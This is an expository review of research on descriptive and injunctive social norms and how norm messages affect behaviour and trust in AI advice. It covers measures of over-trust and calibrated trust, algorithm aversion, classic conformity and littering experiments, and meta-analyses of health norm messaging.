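# Descriptive and injunctive social norms and their effect on trust in AI advice

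## What the two kinds of norm are and how over-trust is measured

A social norm is a standard of behaviour that the members of a group share. Psychologists distinguish two kinds. A descriptive norm is what most members do, or what people believe they do. An injunctive norm is what members approve or disapprove of, or what people believe they approve or disapprove of. Both kinds change behaviour, and both can change how readily a person follows advice from a human or an AI system.

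A chatbot for health workers can advise giving newborns the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, at birth. It can state this advice plainly, add that 84% of the health workers in the area vaccinate at birth, or present vaccination at birth as what Health Department guidelines require. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) wrote versions like these for *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, a study of community health workers in rural India. The medical content is the same in all three versions, but the 84% figure adds a descriptive norm and the guideline adds an injunctive one. Both additions are norm messages, which are statements about what others do or approve of that are meant to change behaviour. The people whose conduct or approval a message reports are its reference group.

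Health workers who follow a government department's guideline may be responding to its rank or expertise as much as to its approval, because the department employs or supervises them and presumably knows more medicine than they do. This makes it an awkward reference group, and any experiment that uses an official source to represent an injunctive norm has the same problem.

### Two norms and two kinds of influence

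The usual definitions come from *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), which separates what people commonly do (the "is" meaning of a norm) from what they approve of (the "ought" meaning). A descriptive norm motivates people because common behaviour looks like evidence of what works: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." Copying the majority also saves effort and usually turns out well. An injunctive norm motivates people because they expect social reward or punishment. The two are easily confused because groups mostly do what they approve of. Littering shows the difference, since most people disapprove of it, yet a floor covered in rubbish is good evidence that many people there do it anyway.

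An older distinction concerns why people go along with others. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) defines informational influence as accepting what someone else provides "as evidence about reality". It defines normative influence as conforming to another's expectations, where meeting them brings good feeling and failing them brings alienation. Deutsch and Gerard observe that the two often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a person can say aloud what the group believes while privately thinking it false, or take an opponent's word as evidence with no wish to please the opponent.

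Their experiment tried to vary the pressure while holding the evidence fixed. It adapted Solomon Asch's line-judging task, in which confederates of the experimenter give plainly wrong answers. Participants who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the confederates' direction, out of 24 trials on which the confederates were wrong. Those who answered anonymously, by button from behind partitions, averaged 5.92. Another anonymous group was told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Its members averaged 12.47 errors, even though going along with a wrong answer hurt their group's chances, and seven of the fifteen mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the others. So pressure matters a good deal. The errors that remained under anonymity look more like informational influence, but it is unclear how much more, since many participants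 had not realised that nobody could identify their answers. Each condition also had only 13 to 15 people.

Descriptive and injunctive norms can each work through both information and pressure. Cialdini and colleagues roughly link descriptive norms to information and injunctive norms to pressure, but the link holds only loosely. A health worker who learns that 84% of her colleagues vaccinate at birth also learns that she will stand out if she waits, which is uncomfortable. If she learns instead that her colleagues approve of vaccinating at birth, she may reason that experienced people have grounds for their approval.

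Moussaoui, White and Desrichard (2023), in *Collective Behaviours*, measured these routes directly. They showed participants in Australia made-up survey results about washing or sanitising hands after coughing or sneezing. The share of people who did it (the descriptive norm) was either about 23% or about 67%, and the share in favour of it (the injunctive norm) was either about 32% or about 70%. Participants then rated how much others would disapprove of them for not washing (normative influence) and whether not washing would be a mistake (informational influence). In the larger of two studies, with 731 participants, both norms raised the expected disapproval, the injunctive norm more strongly. Only the injunctive norm raised the belief that not washing was a mistake, although the descriptive norm should have done so if descriptive norms worked through informational influence and injunctive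 norms through normative influence.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this reversal. "A mistake" can mean a moral lapse as well as an error of fact, so the question may have measured some disapproval as well as information. The study also ran after two years of pandemic hygiene campaigns, when people may have assumed that everyone who approved of handwashing also did it. Still, the result shows that the wording of a message is not enough to infer people's motive for following it. A message about what most people do may work through social pressure, and finding out whether it does requires a separate measurement.

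### Trust, reliance and what counts as too much

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an adviser will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, stresses that one can occur without the other. A health worker with no doctor in reach may act on an answer that she doubts. Someone else may express great trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. Records of real conversations also give limited evidence of trust and reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies, which showed whether a user questioned an answer but mostly not what the user believed or did afterwards.

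Neither a high level of trust nor a high level of reliance is good in itself. It depends on whether the advice is right, and the measures therefore count right and wrong advice separately:

- Over-trust (or overreliance) = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice received.
- Under-trust (or underreliance) = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice received.
- Calibrated trust = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed.

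Calibrated trust also equals 1 minus over-trust minus under-trust. It is 1 when a person follows all the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice, and 0 when the person follows correct and incorrect advice at the same rate. Despite their names, all three measures are based on decisions. Wadhwa and colleagues, for instance, compute calibrated trust from yes-or-no answers about whether the health worker would follow the advice.

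Suppose a health worker receives 20 pieces of advice, 10 right and 10 wrong, and that with plain wording she follows 7 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. A norm message then raises the share she follows from 50% to 70%. That increase is compatible with quite different results:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Over-trust | Under-trust | Calibrated trust |
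|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0.4 |
| Norm message, better outcome | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | 40% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Norm message, no change | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 70% | 50% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Norm message, worse outcome | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 70% | 60% | 20% | 0.2 |

She follows the advice 70% of the time in each of the last three rows, so an experimenter who recorded only that rate could not tell improvement from harm. Measuring only over-trust would not be enough either, because it rises in all three rows, including the one where her discrimination improves.

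An experiment on warmth, which is a social cue but not a norm, produced something close to this pattern. Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, gave 462 working adults recommendations either in neutral language or in language that acknowledged and affirmed the participant's own view. The warm version raised the odds of switching to a correct recommendation by 80% and the odds of abandoning a correct answer for a wrong recommendation by about 50%. The difference between these increases was well within chance. Warmth therefore increased both helpful and harmful following. The design cannot establish whether it made people better or worse at telling good advice from bad, because the AI always recommended the option the participant had not chosen, so its accuracy depended on the participant's first answer.

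Calibrated trust can also mislead. When an adviser is very accurate, it can give a higher score to someone who makes fewer good decisions. If an adviser is right 90 times out of 100, a person who follows every recommendation makes 90 good decisions but scores 0. A person who follows 72 of the 90 right recommendations and only 2 of the 10 wrong ones scores 0.6, but makes at most 80 good decisions. The measure also treats rejecting right advice and following wrong advice as equally serious errors, though in medicine they seldom are.

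It also ignores what the person thought beforehand. A health worker who already knew the vaccination schedule will "follow" correct advice about it without relying on that advice. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter approach that records a first answer, shows the advice, and then records a final answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who started out right keeps their answer despite wrong advice. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review reported relative AI reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched, but neither measure shows whether they were right to do so.

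When the advice is a number, researchers usually measure how far a person moves towards it. With A for the first estimate, R for the recommendation and B for the final estimate, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) gives the formula

weight of advice = (B − A) ÷ (R − A).

If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 143 pounds, is told "163" and settles on 153, they have moved 10 of a possible 20 pounds toward the advice, so their weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. Studies of this kind typically find a mean of about 0.3, but a group can average 0.3 because everyone moves 30% of the way or because three people in ten adopt the advice and seven ignore it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. It also doesn't take the correct answer into account, so it can't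 distinguish reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other research compares human advisers with algorithms. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human adviser over an algorithm that performs as well or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, sometimes their own. The model was more accurate throughout. Participants who had watched it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model do better.

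Algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion, means giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who believed an algorithm had produced the advice gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Dietvorst and colleagues showed what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues point out that participants in those studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human.

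Later reviews also find that the preference depends on the setting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the domain and with how researchers labelled the AI. According to MIT Sloan, another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. It found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, for example when forecasting a product's sales.

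People can show algorithm appreciation without over-trusting the algorithm. In Logg and colleagues' study, participants who favoured the algorithm still gave its advice too little weight. That advice averaged 415 earlier guesses and was one pound off the true weight. Averaging one's own guess with a single random stranger's, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5, is already a good rule, so the algorithm's advice should have received more than 0.5.

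### Where a norm can enter AI advice

A norm can concern the use of AI itself. The health worker might hear that most of her colleagues consult a chatbot, or that her supervisor disapproves of doing so. Such a norm affects whether she opens the chatbot at all, and it may also influence how she treats the answer.

A chatbot's answer can include a norm in its wording, as the line about 84% of health workers does. That norm concerns vaccinating at birth, and its reference group is human. It does not indicate whether using a chatbot is common or respectable, so a worker could accept the norm and still think poorly of the chatbot.

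The health worker can also face a majority made up of chatbots, for example if four of them all recommend vaccination at birth. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more independently they reached it, since systems trained on similar text can share a mistake. Experiments are needed to determine whether people feel any pressure to avoid a chatbot's disapproval.

Lastly, the advice can create a belief about norms. An answer that recommends vaccination at birth without mentioning anyone else may still lead the health worker to conclude that most of her colleagues vaccinate then and would think less of her for waiting. If that conclusion is wrong, the advice has misled her about other people even if it was medically sound. Counting how often she follows right and wrong advice will not reveal this error.

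## How each kind of norm changes what people do

Most of what psychologists know about norms comes from experiments in which people judge the lengths of lines, drop litter or reuse hotel towels. Researchers change what participants learn about other people and then measure how they behave. The results explain a good deal about when each kind of norm affects behavior, although several of the famous findings are weaker than their reputation suggests.

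### Agreeing with a group

In 1935 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published experiments in which people in a dark room judged how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary and only seemed to drift, so nothing in the room showed how far it went. People who judged alone each settled on their own range. When they called out their estimates together, the estimates converged, and people largely kept to the group's range when they later judged alone. They no longer had an audience by then, so the lasting change looks like informational influence, in which people treat one another's answers as evidence.

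Solomon Asch had each student pick which of three lines matched a fourth, a task with an obvious answer, after hearing several confederates answer. *Conformity*, a chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues on Asch's work and its replications, reports that 123 male students took part and that the confederates answered wrongly on 12 of 18 trials. When the confederates were right, the students were right 99% of the time. When the confederates agreed on a wrong answer, the students repeated it on 32% of trials, and three-quarters of the students did so at least once. If just one confederate gave the correct answer, the rate fell to 5%.

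Unanimity therefore matters a great deal, whereas enlarging the majority beyond three or four people adds little. A single ally helps a lot, but the reason is harder to identify, because the ally both weakens the majority's answer as evidence and spares the student from standing alone. Private answering separates these explanations better, because it removes only the audience. Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous participants still made most of the errors that the face-to-face ones did, so fear of being seen to disagree probably does not explain everything.

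Paying people for correct answers is another way to separate them. Adetula and colleagues describe a 2023 replication by Franzen and Mader, who tested 210 people in Switzerland. Participants with no reward for accuracy had an error rate of 33%, almost exactly Asch's figure, compared with 25% for those who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Someone who believed the group would have kept following it to earn the franc, so the drop suggests that some participants had been giving answers they did not believe. The remaining 25% is ambiguous, since a franc may be too little to outweigh the discomfort of disagreeing. The theatre tickets in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment raised the error rate, probably because that prize went to the whole group.

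### Attention to the norm

Asch's students could hardly ignore the group, but outside the laboratory many norms apply at once, and people think about few of them. Cialdini and colleagues proposed focus theory along with their distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms. The theory holds that a norm guides behaviour mainly when a person is paying attention to it. When the two kinds of norm conflict, drawing attention to one should move people towards that one only.

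Their first test took place in a hospital parking garage, which the experimenters either cleaned or covered with litter. They tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car and made sure there were no bins. On the way to their cars, 139 visitors passed a confederate who either dropped a similar handbill or walked by. When the confederate walked by, 14% of visitors littered in the clean garage and 32% in the littered one. When the confederate dropped the handbill, the figures were 6% and 54%.

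Cialdini and colleagues argue that the falling handbill made visitors look at the floor, where they saw what most people did. Simple imitation would have increased littering in both garages, but littering fell from 14% to 6% in the clean garage and rose from 32% to 54% in the littered one. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Littering also fell in an amusement park, from 18% on a clean path to 10% on a path with one handbill, though this drop could have been due to chance. It rose to about 40% on the most littered paths.

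A third experiment had enough people to test the dip properly. The researchers put fliers in the mailboxes of a women's dormitory and watched what 484 residents did with them. When the mailbox area was clean, 10.7% littered. When the only litter was a hollowed-out watermelon rind, 3.6% did, and when rubbish covered the floor, 26.7% did. This time the dip from 10.7% to 3.6% was very unlikely to be due to chance.

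Cialdini and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that people were distancing themselves from whoever had spoiled a clean place. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter from an organisation that promotes reproducible research, reports that a later replication by Bergquist and colleagues (2021) confirmed that clean or dirty surroundings affect littering, but found that even a single piece of litter can encourage it. The evidence for the broad effect of surroundings is therefore stronger than the evidence that one piece of rubbish reduces littering. Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000) provide separate support for the role of attention. In their three experiments with 552 adults, participants followed the norm against littering only when the researchers had first directed their attention to norms, using three different methods.

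A warning can direct attention to the wrong norm. Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park told visitors that it was losing 14 tons of petrified wood a year to theft, mostly in small pieces. The park was condemning theft but also telling visitors that it was common. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues compared four signs at the entrances to three paths in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006). They laid out marked pieces of wood, rotated the signs, and counted the missing pieces after each two-hour period. The 2,655 visitors who took part did not know they were being studied.

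| Wording of the sign | Norm | Pieces taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | Injunctive | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | Injunctive | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood" | Descriptive | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood" | Descriptive | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |

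The researchers expected negative wording to hold attention better and so strengthen whichever norm the sign carried. Consistent with this, visitors took the least wood after a negatively worded request and the most after reading that many others had taken some. But only 55 pieces went missing in total, and one visitor could have taken several. The difference between the two descriptive signs could be due to chance. Every path had a sign, so the experiment cannot show whether mentioning past thefts made visitors steal more than they would have with no sign. The most effective sign also came from the park and showed a prohibition symbol over a visitor's hand, so visitors may have just obeyed it as a rule.

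### The pull towards the average

A message about what most people do also reaches those who already do better. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) tested how such a message affects them. They read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left a note on each door with the household's recent consumption, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy. On a randomly chosen half of the notes, they also drew a smile if the household used less than the average or a frown if it used more. The average was the descriptive norm, and the face added an injunctive norm.

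The table gives the households' average daily consumption, in kilowatt-hours, before the first note and in the week after it.

| Household | Note | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and frown | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and smile | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

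Heavy users cut back, as the researchers hoped. Light users who saw only the average increased their consumption by almost 9%, which Schultz and colleagues call a boomerang effect. Light users who also got a smiley face hardly changed. On this account, people treat the average as a standard and dislike being above or below it, while a sign of approval gives light users a reason to stay below it.

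Some of this movement would probably have happened without any notes, through regression to the mean. A household that used unusually little electricity in the baseline period, perhaps because the family was away, would tend to use more afterwards, and one that used an unusually large amount would tend to use less. Every household in the experiment received the neighbourhood average, so there is no untreated group from which to estimate the size of this effect.

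Light users were randomly assigned to get a smile or not, so comparing the two groups avoids this problem. Schultz and colleagues instead tested each group against its own baseline. Their published statistics imply that the difference between the groups in the first week, 0.65 kilowatt-hours a day, was within chance. The difference over the next three weeks, 0.88 kilowatt-hours a day, was of borderline statistical significance. The experiment therefore supports the idea that approval can prevent a boomerang effect, but less firmly than its fame suggests.

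Whether a behavior is becoming more or less common can matter as well as how common it is. In a retrospective on the energy study, Schultz and colleagues (2018) cite early evidence that people can be motivated to join in when a small but fast-growing share of others do something, but not when that share is large but shrinking.

### Whose behaviour people copy

The strength of a descriptive norm also depends on its reference group. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) studied this with signs in the bathrooms of an American hotel. In the first experiment, 35.1% of guests reused a towel when the sign made the usual appeal to help save the environment, and 44.1% did when it added that almost 75% of guests reused their towels. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

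The second experiment, with 1,595 observations, varied whose behaviour the sign reported while keeping the figure at about 75%:

- Guests who had stayed in the same room: 49.3% reused a towel.
- Guests of the hotel: 44.0%.
- Fellow citizens: 43.5%.
- Men and women, with a separate figure for each: 40.9%.
- No norm, only the environmental appeal: 37.2%.

The same-room sign did better than the other three norm signs combined. This is odd, because a room's previous occupants know no more about towels than other guests do, and people don't identify with them as a group. A separate sample rated "guest in a particular room" as the least important of the identities, far below being a citizen or being male or female. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people learn to follow local behaviour because it is usually the best guide to local conditions, and keep doing so where it has no special value.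 Another possibility is that sharing something uncommon, even a room number, makes strangers feel connected.

Attempts to repeat these results have gone badly. Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, used nearly the same signs in two German hotels. In the larger study, with 724 observations, 83.7% of guests reused a towel after seeing the plain environmental appeal and 81.9% after seeing a norm message. The same-room message did worse than the hotel-wide one, at 78.0% against 85.6%. In the smaller study the same-room message did better, at 82.0% against 71.8%, but that difference could have been due to chance, and the plain appeal did better than both, at 93.3%.

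German guests already reused towels so often that a norm could hardly increase reuse. A figure of 75% may also not have impressed them, though it should have been higher than they expected, since a pilot group from the area had guessed that only 46% of guests reuse towels. Bohner and Schlüter also describe a replication in Austria and Switzerland, where guests used 1.05 towels a day after the same-room message, 1.32 after the plain appeal and 1.63 after the hotel-wide message.

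Carlsson and colleagues (2017) reanalysed seven towel studies together and found a small overall advantage for norm messages, but the result became inconclusive once they allowed the true effect to differ between hotels. The evidence that messages about previous guests in the same room are especially effective is weaker still, since the direction of the difference changes from one study to the next.

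The wrong reference group can make a message backfire. Schultz and colleagues (2018) describe a reanalysis of home energy reports, which compare a household with its neighbours. The reports reduced consumption overall, but consumption rose among politically conservative households that used more energy than the norm, did not donate to environmental groups and did not pay for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues suspect that these households saw saving energy as the norm of a group they wanted to distance themselves from.

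With litter, electricity and towels, one person's effort also achieves little unless others join in. A descriptive norm can therefore work by making people think their own effort will matter, without giving them evidence about the right answer or making them fear disapproval. In the smaller of their two handwashing studies, with 216 students, Moussaoui and colleagues found that people who saw a higher rate of handwashing thought their own handwashing would do more to stop viruses spreading. In the larger study, a higher rate of approval had this effect too. A person deciding whether to believe an adviser usually has no collective goal of this kind, so results from conservation campaigns may not carry over fully to advice.

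### Quick copying and slower judgement

Copying the majority takes little thought, whereas acting on what others approve of requires a person to consider who approves, whether those people would find out and how much their opinion matters. Several researchers have therefore proposed that people use descriptive norms as a mental shortcut and deliberate more over injunctive norms.

Jacobson, Mortensen and Cialdini (2011), in *Bodies Obliged and Unbound*, argue that people use self-control both to resist copying others and to make themselves do what others approve of. Their experiments supported this account, which implies that a tired or hurried person should be more likely to copy the majority and less likely to do what others approve of. In one experiment, which Zou and Savani (2019), in *Descriptive norms for me, injunctive norms for you*, cite from an earlier manuscript, participants first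 saw words connected with one kind of norm. They were then quicker to recognise words about accuracy and efficiency if the first words concerned descriptive norms, and words about social approval if the first words concerned injunctive norms.

The word test shows that people associate the two norms with different goals, but it does not measure how much thought each norm takes. Zou and Savani cite more direct evidence from Kredentser and colleagues (2012), who found that people tend to follow descriptive norms in decisions that need little thought and injunctive norms in decisions that need more.

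If descriptive norms work as a shortcut, people may not notice their influence. For *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents rated other people's behaviour as their least important reason, yet their beliefs about it predicted their own conservation better than the other beliefs in the survey. The same correlation could arise if people who save energy assume that others do too, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. A message about other people's behaviour changed consumption more than messages giving other reasons to conserve. These results suggest that self-reports are a poor measure of a norm's influence.

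Zou and Savani's study compared choosing for oneself with advising someone else. They asked 409 American participants about 30 risky activities. Half rated how likely their peers were to do each one, and the other half rated whether their peers thought people should do it. Participants then rated either how likely they were to do it themselves or how likely they were to encourage a loved one to do it. The table shows the average correlation between the perceived norm and this second rating.

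| | What peers do | What peers think people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Recommendation to a loved one | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Descriptive norms predicted people's own choices better than they predicted recommendations, and injunctive norms did the reverse. Injunctive norms were clearly the stronger predictor of recommendations, but the two norms did not differ reliably in predicting people's own choices. The paper's title, which implies that descriptive norms matter more for those choices, is therefore only half right. Zou and Savani suggest that advisers expect to have to defend a recommendation, which makes them think harder and pay more attention to approval. However, they did not measure how hard participants thought or change their beliefs about peers, and some participants may have inferred their peers' views from their own.

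### When the two norms conflict

Focus theory predicts that when common behaviour and approved behaviour differ, people follow whichever they are attending to. Cialdini and colleagues accidentally found a way to test this. On a windy day during the parking garage experiment, the litter blew against a wall and looked as though someone had swept it there. Almost nobody littered that day, even after seeing the confederate drop a handbill.

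They then repeated the experiment with 127 visitors in a heavily littered garage, where the litter was either scattered across the floor or swept into three large piles. Both arrangements were signs that many people littered there, but the piles were also a sign that somebody objected. When the confederate walked past without dropping anything, littering rates were similar, at 33% among scattered litter and 29% among the piles. When the confederate dropped a handbill, 45% littered among scattered litter and 18% among the piles. Seeing the handbill dropped was therefore associated with more littering where only the descriptive norm was visible and less where there was also a sign of disapproval, although neither change was significant by itself.

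Other experiments suggest that a reminder of the injunctive norm can increase the behavior it forbids. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people littered more in a littered place when it also had a message against littering. The results may differ because swept piles suggest that someone cares enough to clean up, while a sign surrounded by rubbish shows that people ignore it without consequence. None of these experiments compared the two cues directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

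Descriptive and injunctive norms can support each other when they agree. Bohner and Schlüter describe a study at an American holiday resort in which a message combining both norms increased towel reuse, while a purely descriptive message did not, despite almost 400 observations in each condition. Likewise, the smile on the energy notes added approval to a figure that could otherwise lead light users to use more energy.

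### Inferring approval from frequency

People rarely keep the two norms apart. When they learn that a behaviour is common, they tend to conclude that others approve of it. Deutchman and colleagues measured the strength of this inference in five experiments with about 2,300 American participants. Participants read short scenarios about acts such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or wearing socks with sandals. They rated how many people would approve, how moral the act was and how likely they were to do it themselves. After some trivia questions, they read the scenarios again, now told that either 20% or 80% of the people present were doing the act, and gave new ratings.

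Learning that 80% of people did something raised its perceived approval by 0.81 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Learning that 20% did it lowered perceived approval by 0.16. Participants who read the higher figure also expected other people to judge the act as more moral, by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own moral judgement did not change, and their intention to do it rose by only 0.08. These figures cover only acts that people tend to view negatively, because ratings of positive acts were already near the top of the scale.

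People can therefore infer an injunctive norm from a descriptive message. This helps to explain why a higher rate of handwashing led Moussaoui and colleagues' participants to expect more disapproval if they did not wash. It also complicates any experiment that compares a descriptive message with an injunctive one. Researchers can check for this inference by asking participants what they think others approve of.

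The inference is not automatic, however. Participants who already thought an act was common changed their view of how much others approved of it less when told that 80% did it, and more when told that only 20% did. The gap in perceived approval between the 20% and 80% versions was somewhat larger for conventions, such as keeping quiet in a library, than for harmful acts, such as stealing a colleague's lunch. For harmful acts, the 80% figure raised perceived approval, but the 20% figure did not lower it.

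## How much norm messages change behaviour in trials

Each of the experiments on litter, electricity and towels tested a few messages in one or two places, and some of the results did not replicate. Anyone applying norms in a new setting needs to know the average effect of a norm message and how much that effect varies. Meta-analyses estimate both by converting the results of many studies to a common scale and pooling them. The usual scale for trials is the standardised mean difference, d, which is the difference in average outcome between people who got the message and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. If half of a group would do something without a message, a d of 0.1 means that about 54.5% do it with one, and a d of 0.5 means that about 71% do.

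### Messages about health

Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, pooled 89 randomised studies of 85,759 people aged 16 or over in developed countries. They registered their plan in advance. The messages concerned diet, screening, vaccination, alcohol, exercise, prescribing and a few other behaviours. One message to women in Hillingdon, London, said that 7 out of 10 women there had taken part in cervical screening the year before.

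The average effect was 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.19. An effect of that size would raise a behaviour from 50% to about 56%. However, small trials showed bigger effects than large ones, as tends to happen when unsuccessful trials go unpublished. Journals are more likely to publish trials that find an effect, and a small trial can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large.

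Papakonstantinou and colleagues adjusted for publication bias with robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits a range of statistical models and averages their results, giving more weight to models that explain the data better. The models differ in whether they assume a real effect and whether they allow for unsuccessful trials going unpublished. The adjusted effect was 0.01, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.09. They conclude that norm messages do not improve health behaviour.

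That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Small trials can also show bigger effects for a legitimate reason, for example if they measure what people eat right after reading a sign while large ones measure what people do months after getting a letter. No statistical adjustment can fully separate this from selective publication. The paper also reports a Bayes factor, which compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" predict the data, of 0.11. It calls this strong evidence for no effect, but in the notation used there a value below 1 favours an effect. The notation may simply be reversed. The interval is easier to rely on, and it is compatible with a small benefit.

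Large trials are less vulnerable to selective publication, and their results vary considerably. Norm messages had no effect on screening in a trial of 7,173 patients (−0.02) or on appointment attendance in a trial of about 9,300 American veterans (−0.01). But letters that compared 5,055 prescribers with their peers had an effect of 0.34 two years later.

The spread of effects across the whole pool suggests the same. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. Combined with the unadjusted average, this implies that most true effects lie between about −0.2 and 0.5. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give a wider range, −0.43 to 1.19, because they report the lowest and highest single-study results, which include chance error. A norm message could therefore do some harm or a useful amount of good in a new setting.

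Poor trial methods do not seem to explain the positive average. The reviewers rated 34 of the 60 papers as having a low risk of bias, 23 as raising some concerns and 3 as high-risk. When they kept only the low-risk studies, the unadjusted effect rose to 0.19.

A more basic problem is that only 10 of the 89 studies asked participants beforehand what they thought the norm was, and only 17 checked that participants had noticed or understood the message. When a trial without these checks finds no effect, the message may have failed to change participants' beliefs about others, or those beliefs may not affect the behaviour. The second explanation would cast doubt on norm messages in general, not just the one tested.

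### Results by type of message

The pool contains 79 studies of descriptive messages, 4 of injunctive messages and 6 that combined the two. Some of the descriptive messages, such as the notes about household electricity, also gave feedback on the recipient's own behaviour. The table shows how far each type's effect was above or below the average for all types, before the adjustment for publication bias.

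| Type of message | Studies | Difference from average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunctive | 4 | −0.07 | −0.44 to 0.29 |
| Descriptive and injunctive combined | 6 | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 |
| Feedback against a percentage of others | 22 | −0.01 | −0.15 to 0.14 |
| Feedback against the average | 5 | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |
| Percentage of people who do it | 23 | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| Number of people who do it | 6 | −0.10 | −0.34 to 0.15 |
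| General statement about people, no figure | 13 | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.21 |
| Typical person, with a figure | 7 | 0.14 | −0.15 to 0.43 |
| Typical person, no figure | 3 | −0.01 | −0.36 to 0.35 |

None of these differences between message types is distinguishable from zero, and they nearly disappeared after the adjustment. But the intervals are too wide to conclude that the types work equally well, especially for injunctive messages.

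Three of the four injunctive studies were tiny, with effects of 0.22 on sunscreen use among 32 people, 0.47 on diet among 78 and −0.33 on diet among 36. In the fourth, Schmidtke and colleagues sent letters about vaccination to healthcare workers. The injunctive letter, a descriptive letter and a letter combining both norms each had an effect of 0.00, with about 2,500 people in each comparison. This is the best direct comparison of the two norms in the pool.

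### Feedback to doctors and nurses

An earlier review looks more encouraging. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* (Tang, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) examined randomised trials that used norms to change healthcare workers' behaviour, for example to get them to prescribe fewer antibiotics or order the right tests. Across 100 comparisons with a control group, the average improvement was 0.08, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.10.

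There are good reasons to expect feedback to work on professionals even if a poster does not work on the public. A poster that says most people eat enough vegetables does not tell readers whether they eat enough themselves. In one of the trials, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to tell general practices that they prescribed antibiotics at a higher rate than 80% of practices in their area. The practices probably did not know this, and the comparison was with colleagues who see similar patients. The letter also listed three things to do differently and made clear that a senior official had seen their figures. Doctors prescribe every day, so they could act on the letter at once.

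These advantages make it hard to tell how much the norm itself contributed. In 88 of the 100 comparisons, the norm came with feedback on the worker's own behaviour, and many interventions also added reminders or advice. The results by type were as follows.

| Intervention | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with others | 33 | 0.05 |
| Message from a credible source, such as a senior expert | 7 | 0.30 |
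| Comparison and credible source | 8 | 0.16 |
| Praise | 2 | 0.03 |
| Comparison and praise | 2 | 0.39 |
| Comparison and prompts | 5 | 0.33 |
| Comparison, prompts and instructions | 5 | 0.01 |

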